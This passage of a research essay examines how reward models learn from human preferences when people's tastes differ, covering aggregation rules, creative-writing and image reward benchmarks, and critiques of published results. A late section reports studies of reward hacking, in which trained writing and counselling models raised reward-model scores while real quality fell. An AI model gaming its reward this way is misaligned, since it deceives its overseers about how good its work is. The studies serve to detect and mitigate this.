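Lack of function could still matter indirectly, if people disagree more about things that serve no function. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate the same pictures or sounds twice. Some of the variation in ratings arises because certain pictures please nearly everyone, which is shared taste. Some arises because certain pictures please particular people both times, which is private taste. The rest is mostly noise. The private share is

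private / (private + shared)

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, introduced this measure and found in three experiments that private taste mattered about as much as shared taste in judging faces. Earlier researchers believed that people mostly agree about faces, partly because they misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which comes out high whenever there are many raters. For example, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, reported an alpha of 0.92 for abstract art, close to the maximum of 1, although the average correlation between two people's ratings was only about 0.2.

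Leder and colleagues showed 95 young women 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces. Half the women rated the pictures by their own taste, and their private share was 74% for art and 36% for faces. Ratings a week apart had an average correlation of 0.71, so the disagreement about art was not due to carelessness. The other half rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. Their private share was still 68% for art and 27% for faces, so telling raters to judge on behalf of others would probably not remove much disagreement about art.

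In experiments by Edward Vessel and colleagues, described in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated pictures and pressed keys to keep their favourites on the screen. On both measures, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and little about architecture or art. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri recalculated the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, and found 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for buildings and 0.31 for artworks.

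Twin studies help show where private taste comes from. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins rate 200 faces. They estimated that a person's preferences agree about 50% with other people's, and traced the differences mainly to experiences that even twins do not share. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the twins' ratings of faces, scenes and abstract images. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated pairs. Even people with the same genes and childhood home therefore differ a good deal in their tastes.

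| What people judged | Private share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 74% | Leder and colleagues |
| Faces | 36% | Leder and colleagues |
| Speech to adults | 75% | Bruder and colleagues |
| Pop singing | 74% | Bruder and colleagues |
| Operatic singing | 61% | Bruder and colleagues |
| Lullabies | 61% | Bruder and colleagues |
| Speech to infants | 59% | Bruder and colleagues |

Bignardi and colleagues instead measured how much of the total variation in ratings, including noise, came from stable differences between individuals. The share was 69% for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes.

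The results for pictures suggest that function has an indirect effect. Vessel thinks people agree about faces and landscapes because such judgments are more likely to affect daily decisions, whereas nothing pushes tastes in art to converge. The results for voices do not fit this explanation. Bruder and colleagues asked 62 people in Germany to rate recordings of 22 trained singers. The researchers predicted most agreement about lullabies, less about pop and least about opera, because they considered lullabies the most universal and opera the most artificial. Listeners agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and agreed least about ordinary speech to adults, which has the most obvious use. Half the listeners liked opera, and Bruder and colleagues suspect that its fans had learned common standards. If so, culture can lead people to share a taste that has no evolutionary function.

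Helpfulness and safety seem less contested than art, though the studies measure agreement differently. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% among trained raters in two early chatbot projects. If every pair of answers were equally contested, a 37% rate would correspond to a split of about 75 to 25 and a score gap of 1.1, and a 23% rate to a split of about 87 to 13 and a gap of 1.9. For a 60 to 40 split, two raters would disagree 48% of the time. On safety, *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 86% of 1,440 responses from Arabic language models when labeling each one safe or unsafe, and on 78% when choosing among three categories.

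People can disagree about useful work too. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which specialists in language technology disagreed substantially about which research ideas were novel. On moral questions, almost everyone condemns torturing animals for fun, but large, determined groups disagree about abortion and assisted dying. A single score would treat the losing side of such a dispute much as it treats lovers of rough prose. Disagreement therefore puts many tastes in art at a real disadvantage, and tastes in faces and landscapes at a smaller one, but it also affects plenty of values with obvious practical importance.

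### Measuring how strongly people feel

Nearly everyone rejects both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model, which learns rewards from choices alone, gives both the same gap in reward between the better and worse answers. One remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five raters state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the raters roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then fitted rewards whose differences matched the stated payments. On pairs held back from training, these rewards predicted payments with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices alone.

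If the supporters of the polished style would pay £1 for it and the supporters of the rough style would pay £3, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so rough leads by 0.6, whereas polished led by 0.41 in the votes. The losing style still almost disappears. At β = 0.1, polished would make up only 0.2% of outputs. Whitfill and Slocum also set out to capture a single developer's preferences, and they suggest rescaling each rater's payments to the same spread. That stops rich raters from dominating, but it hides the difference between someone who cares intensely about everything and someone who cares little about anything.

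### Keeping a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% vote for polished means that the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. If both standard deviations are 1, the gap between the means is 0.36, and if both are 10, it is 3.6. That one vote cannot tell a small difference from a large one that divides people, so the model has to estimate the spread from comparisons with other options.

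Models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, can detect conflict between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which judgements were which. The text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, a sign that the raters were applying different standards. The researchers then penalised answers whose predicted scores were widely spread. On prompts designed to elicit harm, a standard reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version with the penalty. That version's accuracy about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

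For taste, the same penalty could make matters worse. Suppose people value their favourite style at 1 and the other at −1, and everyone values a bland third style at 0.1. The polished style has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives it a score of −0.29. The rough style scores even lower, so the bland style wins although it is nobody's favourite. An engineer who knows that a style divides people would do better to offer a choice. Some makers of image datasets instead filter out the pairs on which raters disagree.

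### Learning each person's taste

A reward model given each user's preferred style could please all of them. If it had to predict the style, it would have to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than giving everyone the polished style.

Current models do not exceed that threshold by much in the arts. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 reward models on 2,830 questions from different people. Each question came with two answers, one written to meet that person's requirements and one written to avoid them. Arts and entertainment was the hardest of the three subject areas for 19 of the 22 models. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% of the time in that area and about 76% in each of the other two, lifestyle and society.

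Most of the models were given no information about the user, so it is more informative to compare the five that Ma and colleagues trained on the same base model. On the arts, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59%, and four personalised models scored between 49% and 60%. The two strongest personalised models beat the Bradley-Terry model by 6 to 10 percentage points on lifestyle and society, but were no better on the arts.

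Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark has only one question per user, which gives a personalised model little to learn from. Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for several questions per user. The questions also concern what people wanted to know about the arts, not which paintings or songs they like. With 767 arts questions, a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

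More data would help only if it came from people with the relevant tastes. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that a learner can identify individual recommendations only if its users are varied enough to reveal the relevant differences. The learner would detect a taste for rough prose if forty percent of users had it, but not if none did.

Users could instead describe their tastes in words, but some qualities are hard to convey to a language model. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model label texts according to a concept and a second model infer the concept from the labels. The second model inferred some concepts well, such as a joke ending with a surprise. For others, such as "comic voice", the trend across models suggested that even much larger models would fail. People had moderate to high agreement about 76%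 of these difficult concepts, so private taste cannot fully explain the difficulty.

### Rules that protect minorities

Engineers can also change how the votes become outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several alternatives to standard RLHF as ways to make the voting rule explicit, though they are not yet settled practice. These alternatives give very different results for the two styles when the chatbot doesn't know who is asking and both groups feel equally strongly.

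| Method | Share of outputs in the rough style | Users who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 59.7% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 0% | 60% |
| Preference matching | 40% | 52% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 52% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, no penalty | 50% | 50% |

Xiao and colleagues introduced preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the best possible outputs match the votes exactly. In practice, it brought the outputs closer to the votes but did not match them exactly. Their measure of mismatch, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one language model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another.

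Random dictatorship picks a rater at random for each output and follows that rater's preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that gives raters no reason to lie. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Even if only 1% of people liked the rough style, MaxMin-RLHF would still give it half the outputs, provided it treated those people as a separate group.

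Nash learning looks for a mixture of outputs that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. Here that mixture consists entirely of the polished style, so the minority gets nothing. Nash learning is better at protecting average satisfaction. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about how far a method that learns only from comparisons can fall short of the best average satisfaction. Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, and with enough data Nash learning keeps that loss as small as any such method can. But one group can do badly even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* therefore examines whether the same guarantee can hold for many groups at once, including overlapping ones, if somebody specifies the groups in advance. It is easier to specify groups by age or nationality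 than by a fondness for rough prose, which few surveys would ask about.

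## Experiments on creative writing

Readers often disagree about fiction and poetry, but they agree about many pairs of texts, and a reward model could still get those wrong. In the usual test, a model compares two responses to the same prompt, and its score is how often it picks the one that people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Researchers have tested scalar reward models, which give each text a single number; generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict; and language-model judges, which are general chatbots with no special training for the task.

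### Pairs chosen to differ in quality alone

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to separate taste from correctness. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has prompts in 51 categories, from poems and martial-arts fiction to product manuals. One prompt is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard, with an old shopping list still on its door. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish.

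Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or in some other distracting way. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. They tested 21 models on all the pairs and first published the results in October 2025. The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the fourteen language-model judges 53.9%, while one generative reward model reached 81.8% in English. They concluded that current RLHF methods mostly learn to detect errors, and that learning taste may require explicit reasoning.

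| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

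The individual scores don't support such a broad conclusion. The 52.7% is the average for scalar models, while the 81.8% is the score of the best generative model. The three generative models average 64.6%, and without the best of them, the top generative model only matches the top scalar model in English. All three write out reasons, so reasoning cannot explain why one of them leads the others by 19 points or more. Several of the chatbots also reasoned before judging, and two of them, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, scored 61% and 48% in English.

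The scalar average is also a poor guide to what scalar models can do. It includes AceMath, which was built to mark mathematics and wouldn't be expected to judge poetry well. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is far above chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two such different models are unlikely to produce such similar results, so one row is probably a copying error.

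Ying and colleagues also report that models' scores vary widely between genres. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category had only about eleven pairs, although the article's stated minimum is 20 per category in each language. AceMath's 18.2% would then be two right out of eleven. Eleven coin tosses give a result at least that far from even about one time in fifteen, so a table with hundreds of entries should contain some like it by chance.

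The texts were matched less closely than the description suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that favored longer texts might therefore beat chance. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes little, because three people choosing between two texts always produce a majority unless someone calls a tie. There is also no score for an expert who had not helped label the pairs, so it is hard to say how far 62% falls short of what a person could achieve.

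The order of the texts may also be a problem, since Ying and colleagues do not mention varying it. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of the pairs to newer judges in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5.2 scored 53%. Changing the order changed GPT-5.2's verdict on 46% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62% and Kimi-K2.6's on only 11%.

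A judge that picks the same position both times a pair is shown, with the order swapped, is right exactly once, so those pairs pull its score towards 50%. DeepSeek's overall score was 58%. If 62% of the pairs contributed 50%, it must have agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the rest. The same calculation for Kimi gives 57%. Despite its low overall score, DeepSeek can therefore recognise the better text fairly well when position doesn't decide its verdict. Chen and colleagues published these figures in June 2026, and newer models have already replaced the ones they tested.

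### Writing with and without a practical use

If writing were harder to judge when it serves no function, reward models should do worse on stories and poems than on functional documents such as manuals and meeting minutes. WritingPreferenceBench allows a rough comparison because its annotators used the same four-point scale for every genre. The published scores, averaged over models and languages, are below.

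| Type of model | Functional documents | Promotional writing | Fiction | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 55.1% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Generative reward models | 65.8% | 56.0% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| Language-model judges | 54.1% | 48.6% | 59.5% | 60.3% |

Only the scalar models show the expected pattern, and much of it comes from the two suspicious rows, which both have 33.9% for English fiction. Without those rows, the gap between functional documents and fiction shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.6. The other two types of model do better on fiction and poetry than on functional documents. Of the eight genres, the generative models do worst on promotional writing, such as slogans and marketing emails, which has a very obvious use.

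The gap between functional documents and fiction also reversed between languages. In English, the language-model judges averaged 62% on functional documents and 53% on fiction, but in Chinese they averaged 46% and 66%. Lack of function should have the same effect in both languages, so something else must be causing the reversal. It could be the prompts, the annotators (four for English, seven for Chinese) or the models' training data.

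This evidence is weak. Each model's poetry scores rest on about 36 pairs across both languages, and nobody matched the genres for how much readers agree about them. The genres also differ in practical use, not in evolutionary function. The same taste may lead people to admire an elegant cover letter and a sonnet, and the functional group includes eulogies. The results give no reason to think that uselessness makes writing harder to judge, but they could easily miss a modest effect.

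### Training on readers' votes

Most reward models learn mainly from comparisons of helpful, correct or safe answers, so they may judge stories badly simply because they were trained on few. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction for one another's prompts and readers vote on it. It paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred.

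Raw vote counts are misleading because a story that appears early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the later story won, each story had at least ten upvotes, and the gap was at least 25%. The longer story still won in 65% of these pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. They kept 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later ones for testing.

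Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge at the time that was not trained for the task, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter scalar reward model, trained on the LitBench pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry method, reached 78%. Selecting the training pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A smaller model levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs selected without accounting for posting times. When trained on over a million pairs selected to account for posting times but not length, it levelled off at 70% and in most cases scored the longer story much higher.

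A scalar model can therefore learn a good deal about which stories people like, which suggests that the low scores on WritingPreferenceBench are due more to missing data than to a flaw in the method. The comparison is loose, though, because LitBench trained and tested its models on stories from the same forum, written by people rather than chatbots, and a model should do better on text similar to its training data.

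*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supports the same explanation with a different test. Models had to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% before training on about 100,000 pairs of stories and 75.0% afterward. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%.

Eight reward models built by other researchers scored between 15% and 50%, three of them clearly below 25%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so these three must have consistently favoured some quality that was more common in the stories labelled worse. That quality may be machine authorship, because existing models did worse when the preferred story was by a person. The eight models showed little sign of a special problem with creativity, averaging 28.5% on sets where creativity mainly distinguished the best story and 30.6% where fluency did. The labels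 themselves may be biased towards language models' preferences, since four language models first ranked most of the stories and people then checked the result.

### What upvotes measure

An upvote records that a reader of one forum enjoyed a story enough to click. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. One winning story was about a tyrannical queen who overcame her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing but were seldom ungrammatical. Fein and colleagues also cite evidence that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote partly for social reasons.

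Vote totals, like Bradley-Terry scores, barely reflect how strongly readers feel, but researchers still rely on them. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (November 2026) trains its judge to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. A model that does this well has learned which stories the forum's users favour, but might still serve readers with other tastes badly.

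Fein and colleagues tested whether people agreed with their reward model about new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the model ranked 64 stories, and ten or more people compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time, a modest margin for stories from opposite ends of a ranking. The 57% isn't directly comparable with 78%, because it counts individual choices, and even a perfect model of the average reader would often be wrong about individuals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on Reddit stories, did no better than chance on the new stories.

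### Reasons before the verdict

LitBench also contradicts the idea that judging taste requires explicit reasoning. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained models to write out reasons first. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rewarding Creativity*, which tested reward models on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Their best generative model scored 68.3%, while a scalar model of the same size scored 54.1%, which is hard to tell from guessing on so few pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%.

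How the models were trained to reason may explain the difference. Fein and colleagues had their models imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also began with imitation, using about 1,400 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever its verdict matched the label. This second stage raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried both methods on a judge with four billion parameters and measured its agreement with a much larger judge trained on LitBench votes. Agreement started at 60.0% and reached 64.7% with imitation of written reasoning and 83.2% with reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches a model to produce plausible criticism, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only reasoning that ends in the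 right verdict.

The amount of data may matter too. The screenwriters compared just over 4,000 pairs for training, less than a tenth of LitBench's total, and language models supplied further labels. A generative model can express its existing knowledge of plot and character in words, which should help most when labels are scarce. A scalar model has to learn from the labels how to convert that knowledge into a number. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess, and no experiment has tested it by varying the amount of data.

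Li and colleagues then trained a story-writing model with their generative reward model. On 300 new prompts, people preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59% of the time and Gemini's 25% of the time, and the rest were ties. They also preferred its stories to those of a model trained the same way but with the scalar reward model in 63% of comparisons. These results are stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, because people judged what the trained model wrote.

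Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model can write an unreliable critique and still choose correctly, because only two verdicts are possible. Training that rewards the verdict then reinforces the critique as well. A model that praises a story's originality may therefore have chosen it for some other reason, unless something in its training tied the explanation to the choice. To address this, they derive a checklist from human-written critiques. A correct verdict earns 1 point plus a bonus that depends on how well the critique covers the checklist, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. This method improved accuracy on all seven tests they tried, including LitBench.

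### Expert and lay readers

Reddit voters, screenwriters and trained annotators may want different things from a story. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely in ranking poetry and prose. Li, Lei and colleagues cite more recent work in which evaluators of creative writing agreed poorly. Both findings can be true, since experts may share standards they learned together, as opera fans seem to.

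Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five collections of judgments by critics, students and lay readers to find out why studies of AI fiction reach conflicting results. They estimated which features of a text each reader rewarded and found two broad groups. Readers in the first group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language, while those in the second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop and how emotion rises and falls. The same machine-written story could do well in one study and badly in another because different people had read it.

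Experts have often judged machine fiction harshly. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass experts' tests than stories by professional authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) suggests that further training can change this. In its experiment, trained writers and language models imitated the same famous authors. When the models worked from a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human versions, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works, experts preferred the model's versions, and lay readers also shifted towards them.

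That further training relied on imitating books, not on preferences, so it shows that language models can produce writing experts like when given suitable examples, but not that preference learning can recover expert taste. A reward model that learned only from Reddit votes might represent lay readers accurately and still give too little weight to what experts value, because of whose choices the engineers collected. The same would happen with medical advice if they asked patients but not doctors to review it.

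### Training a writer to raise the score

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs matters less once a language model is trained to score highly on it, because the language model then produces texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. To test what happens, Raychev and colleagues used judges of several sizes to train story-writing models. Each writer produced two stories for a prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the writer more likely to produce stories like it. They then used their largest judge, which agreed with LitBench votes 79% of the time, to give the writers chess-style ratings.

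Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that gave only a verdict, at every model size, but the writers trained with them were worse in seven of eight comparisons. When judges and writers had four billion parameters, the writer trained with a verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, while the one trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual chess rating scale, the first writer at its peak would beat the second at its peak in about 71% of comparisons. All these ratings come from a model trained on votes, not from readers, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

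The fall from 803 to 501 looks like reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its work. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this with LitBench's own scalar reward model, which they used to train a language model on 12,414 story prompts. The reward model's scores for the stories rose throughout training, but the stories' score on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of cases in which the model's private reasoning mentioned the Reddit forum that the prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%.

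Baldo and colleagues tried to stop this with penalties that they updated during training. Every five steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of 32 stories, looked for bad habits in the high-scoring ones, and described at most one new habit to penalise. A judge then checked every new story for the habits on the list. The reward became

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the story)

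where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for story y and prompt x. A habit left the list when the judge no longer found it in any story.

The method found fifteen habits, many of which would be familiar to editors. Five of them are:

- Stakes grow to a cosmic scale, as with a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.
- A villain hears one short speech and abandons everything he believed.
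- The story continues through several sentimental epilogues after its natural end.
- Characters deliver philosophical lectures instead of talking.
- A surprise revelation shows that the hero's harmful act secretly saved many lives.

With the penalties, the separate test score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, although the reward model's own score was lower than before. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because no people rated the stories and GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the separate test. It would naturally give higher scores to stories that avoided the habits it had proposed penalizing.

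Reward hacking also occurred when the writing had an obvious use. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on the judgments of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score kept rising, but the quality of the counselling, measured by a separate test, improved and then declined. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. The researchers then retrained the reward model on 15,000 extra pairs chosen to correct the faults they had found, but the counselling model learned to exploit new ones. Reward hacking is therefore not evidence that the reward model has trouble with values that serve no function.

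Agreement with readers establishes little about what a reward model has learned. Science fiction is common on the forum, and "galactic" may have been more frequent in stories that readers liked for other reasons. One reward model might respond to invention and another to the vocabulary of popular stories, and both could agree with 78% of the votes. Their scores would diverge if somebody added "galactic" to a story about a family dinner, or removed the twist from a space adventure but kept its vocabulary.

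Xia and colleagues already train their reward model on similar pairs. They have a language model rewrite one aspect of a human story, such as its ending, and treat the original as the better version. Pairs like these could test whether a reward model can distinguish better endings from worse ones, but people would have to write some of the worse versions. Otherwise the reward model could pass by identifying the machine-written ending.

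## Experiments on images and music

A reward model for images has to score a picture on how well it fits its prompt and how much people will like it. These criteria usually agree, but they conflict when somebody asks for an anti-aesthetic image, one that is deliberately ugly, blurred, clashing or bleak for an artistic purpose. Most people would then prefer a picture that doesn't fit the prompt.

### Prompts that ask for ugliness

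Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, created this conflict on purpose. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 captions of ordinary photographs to ask for two to four qualities that rating guidelines usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Ten image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten caption. A language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's. Guo and colleagues then gave each reward model the rewritten caption with both pictures, and counted how often it scored the better-fitting picture higher.

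Six of the models they tested had learned from human preferences. The newest is HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). CLIP and BLIP only measure how well a picture matches a text.

| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Mostly recruited raters | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Recruited raters | 56.5% |
| MPS | Recruited raters | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | Recruited raters | 76.2% |
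| HPS | People using image generators | 83.5% |
| PickScore | People using image generators | 85.1% |
| CLIP | No preference data | 91.3% |
| BLIP | No preference data | 96.5% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models do very badly at this task. HPSv3 did, choosing the wrong picture more than half the time, and HPSv2.1 did little better than chance. But PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general chatbot that scored 85.3%. All six reward models did worse than CLIP and BLIP, so the prompts cannot have been too complicated for a small model. However, the test favors CLIP and BLIP. The published figures imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so lacking a sense of beauty would not have lowered a model's score.

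The two best preference-trained models learned from people who were using an image generator themselves. Someone who asked for a murky picture has a reason to choose the murky one, while a recruited rater judges a stranger's request. This may explain part of the difference, but the six models also differ in design and size.

HPSv3's scores for individual pairs show how large the penalty can be. For a prompt that asked for bad lighting and a noisy, low-quality picture, HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the clean picture and 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. In two other pairs, the clean picture scored 14.56 against 11.89 and 10.43 against 6.50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even the smallest of these gaps, 2.67, would mean that about 94% of people prefer the clean picture as an answer to that pair's prompt.

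HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images typically get between 10 and 15. This comparison is weak because raters compare images made for the same prompt, so their choices do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. The same problem affects a larger test by Guo and colleagues, in which about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below nine of the eleven image generators that Ma and colleagues had ranked. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so at least for models of this general kind, the low scores are not caused by failing to recognise what the paintings show.

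Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring both images in each pair against the same prompt. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, extreme exposure and similar effects. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both against a prompt that asked for the effect, and gave the clean image 5.9 points more on average. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the faults of analogue film.

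Part of that gap could be a bias against real photographs. HPSv3's training data included real photographs, but Ma and colleagues had chosen them from the top tenth of each category on an automatic beauty score, which left few that were rough on purpose.

### How HPSv3's makers filtered their data

Ma and colleagues wanted reliable labels, which is sensible when some raters are careless. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and the artists agreed about 80% of the time. Prospective raters had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each new pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%.

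The entrance test excludes people with less common taste as well as careless people. Somebody who agrees with the artists' verdicts 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, while somebody whose taste is less common and who agrees 60% of the time has a 5% chance.

The confidence filter has a stronger effect. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer the polished style and 40% prefer the rough one, and that nine raters judge each of many such pairs. One published example reached a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine raters in agreement, so suppose that eight votes are enough to pass the filter. The polished picture then gets enough votes in 7.1% of pairs and the rough one in 0.4%. The filter removes the other 92.6% of pairs before training.

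Among the pairs that remain, the polished picture wins 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on them would put the two styles 2.9 points apart instead of 0.41, penalizing the rough style as if it were a factual error. The filter therefore removes most contested pairs and makes raters appear to agree on the rest. With 19 raters and a threshold of 18, fewer than one contested pair in a thousand would pass the filter.

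Guo and colleagues argue that this filtering discards the disagreements in which unconventional taste would appear. It does, but it covered only about 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in HPSv3's training data. Another 250,000 came from an older dataset and were filtered by a separate model. The remaining 620,000 came from other sources without the 95% filter, and 500,000 of those recorded the choices of people using image generators, so some contested preferences did reach HPSv3.

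The instructions probably matter as well, since they told raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and to "not only consider the text and image correlation". A rater following them could reasonably mark down an ugly picture even if the prompt had asked for one.

HPSv3 produces a spread as well as an average for each score, which could in principle show where people disagree. But it can learn little about disagreement from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. *HPSv3++*, a successor, adjusts its scores for the image generator's ability and training stage, neither of which indicates the user's taste.

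### Attractive faces

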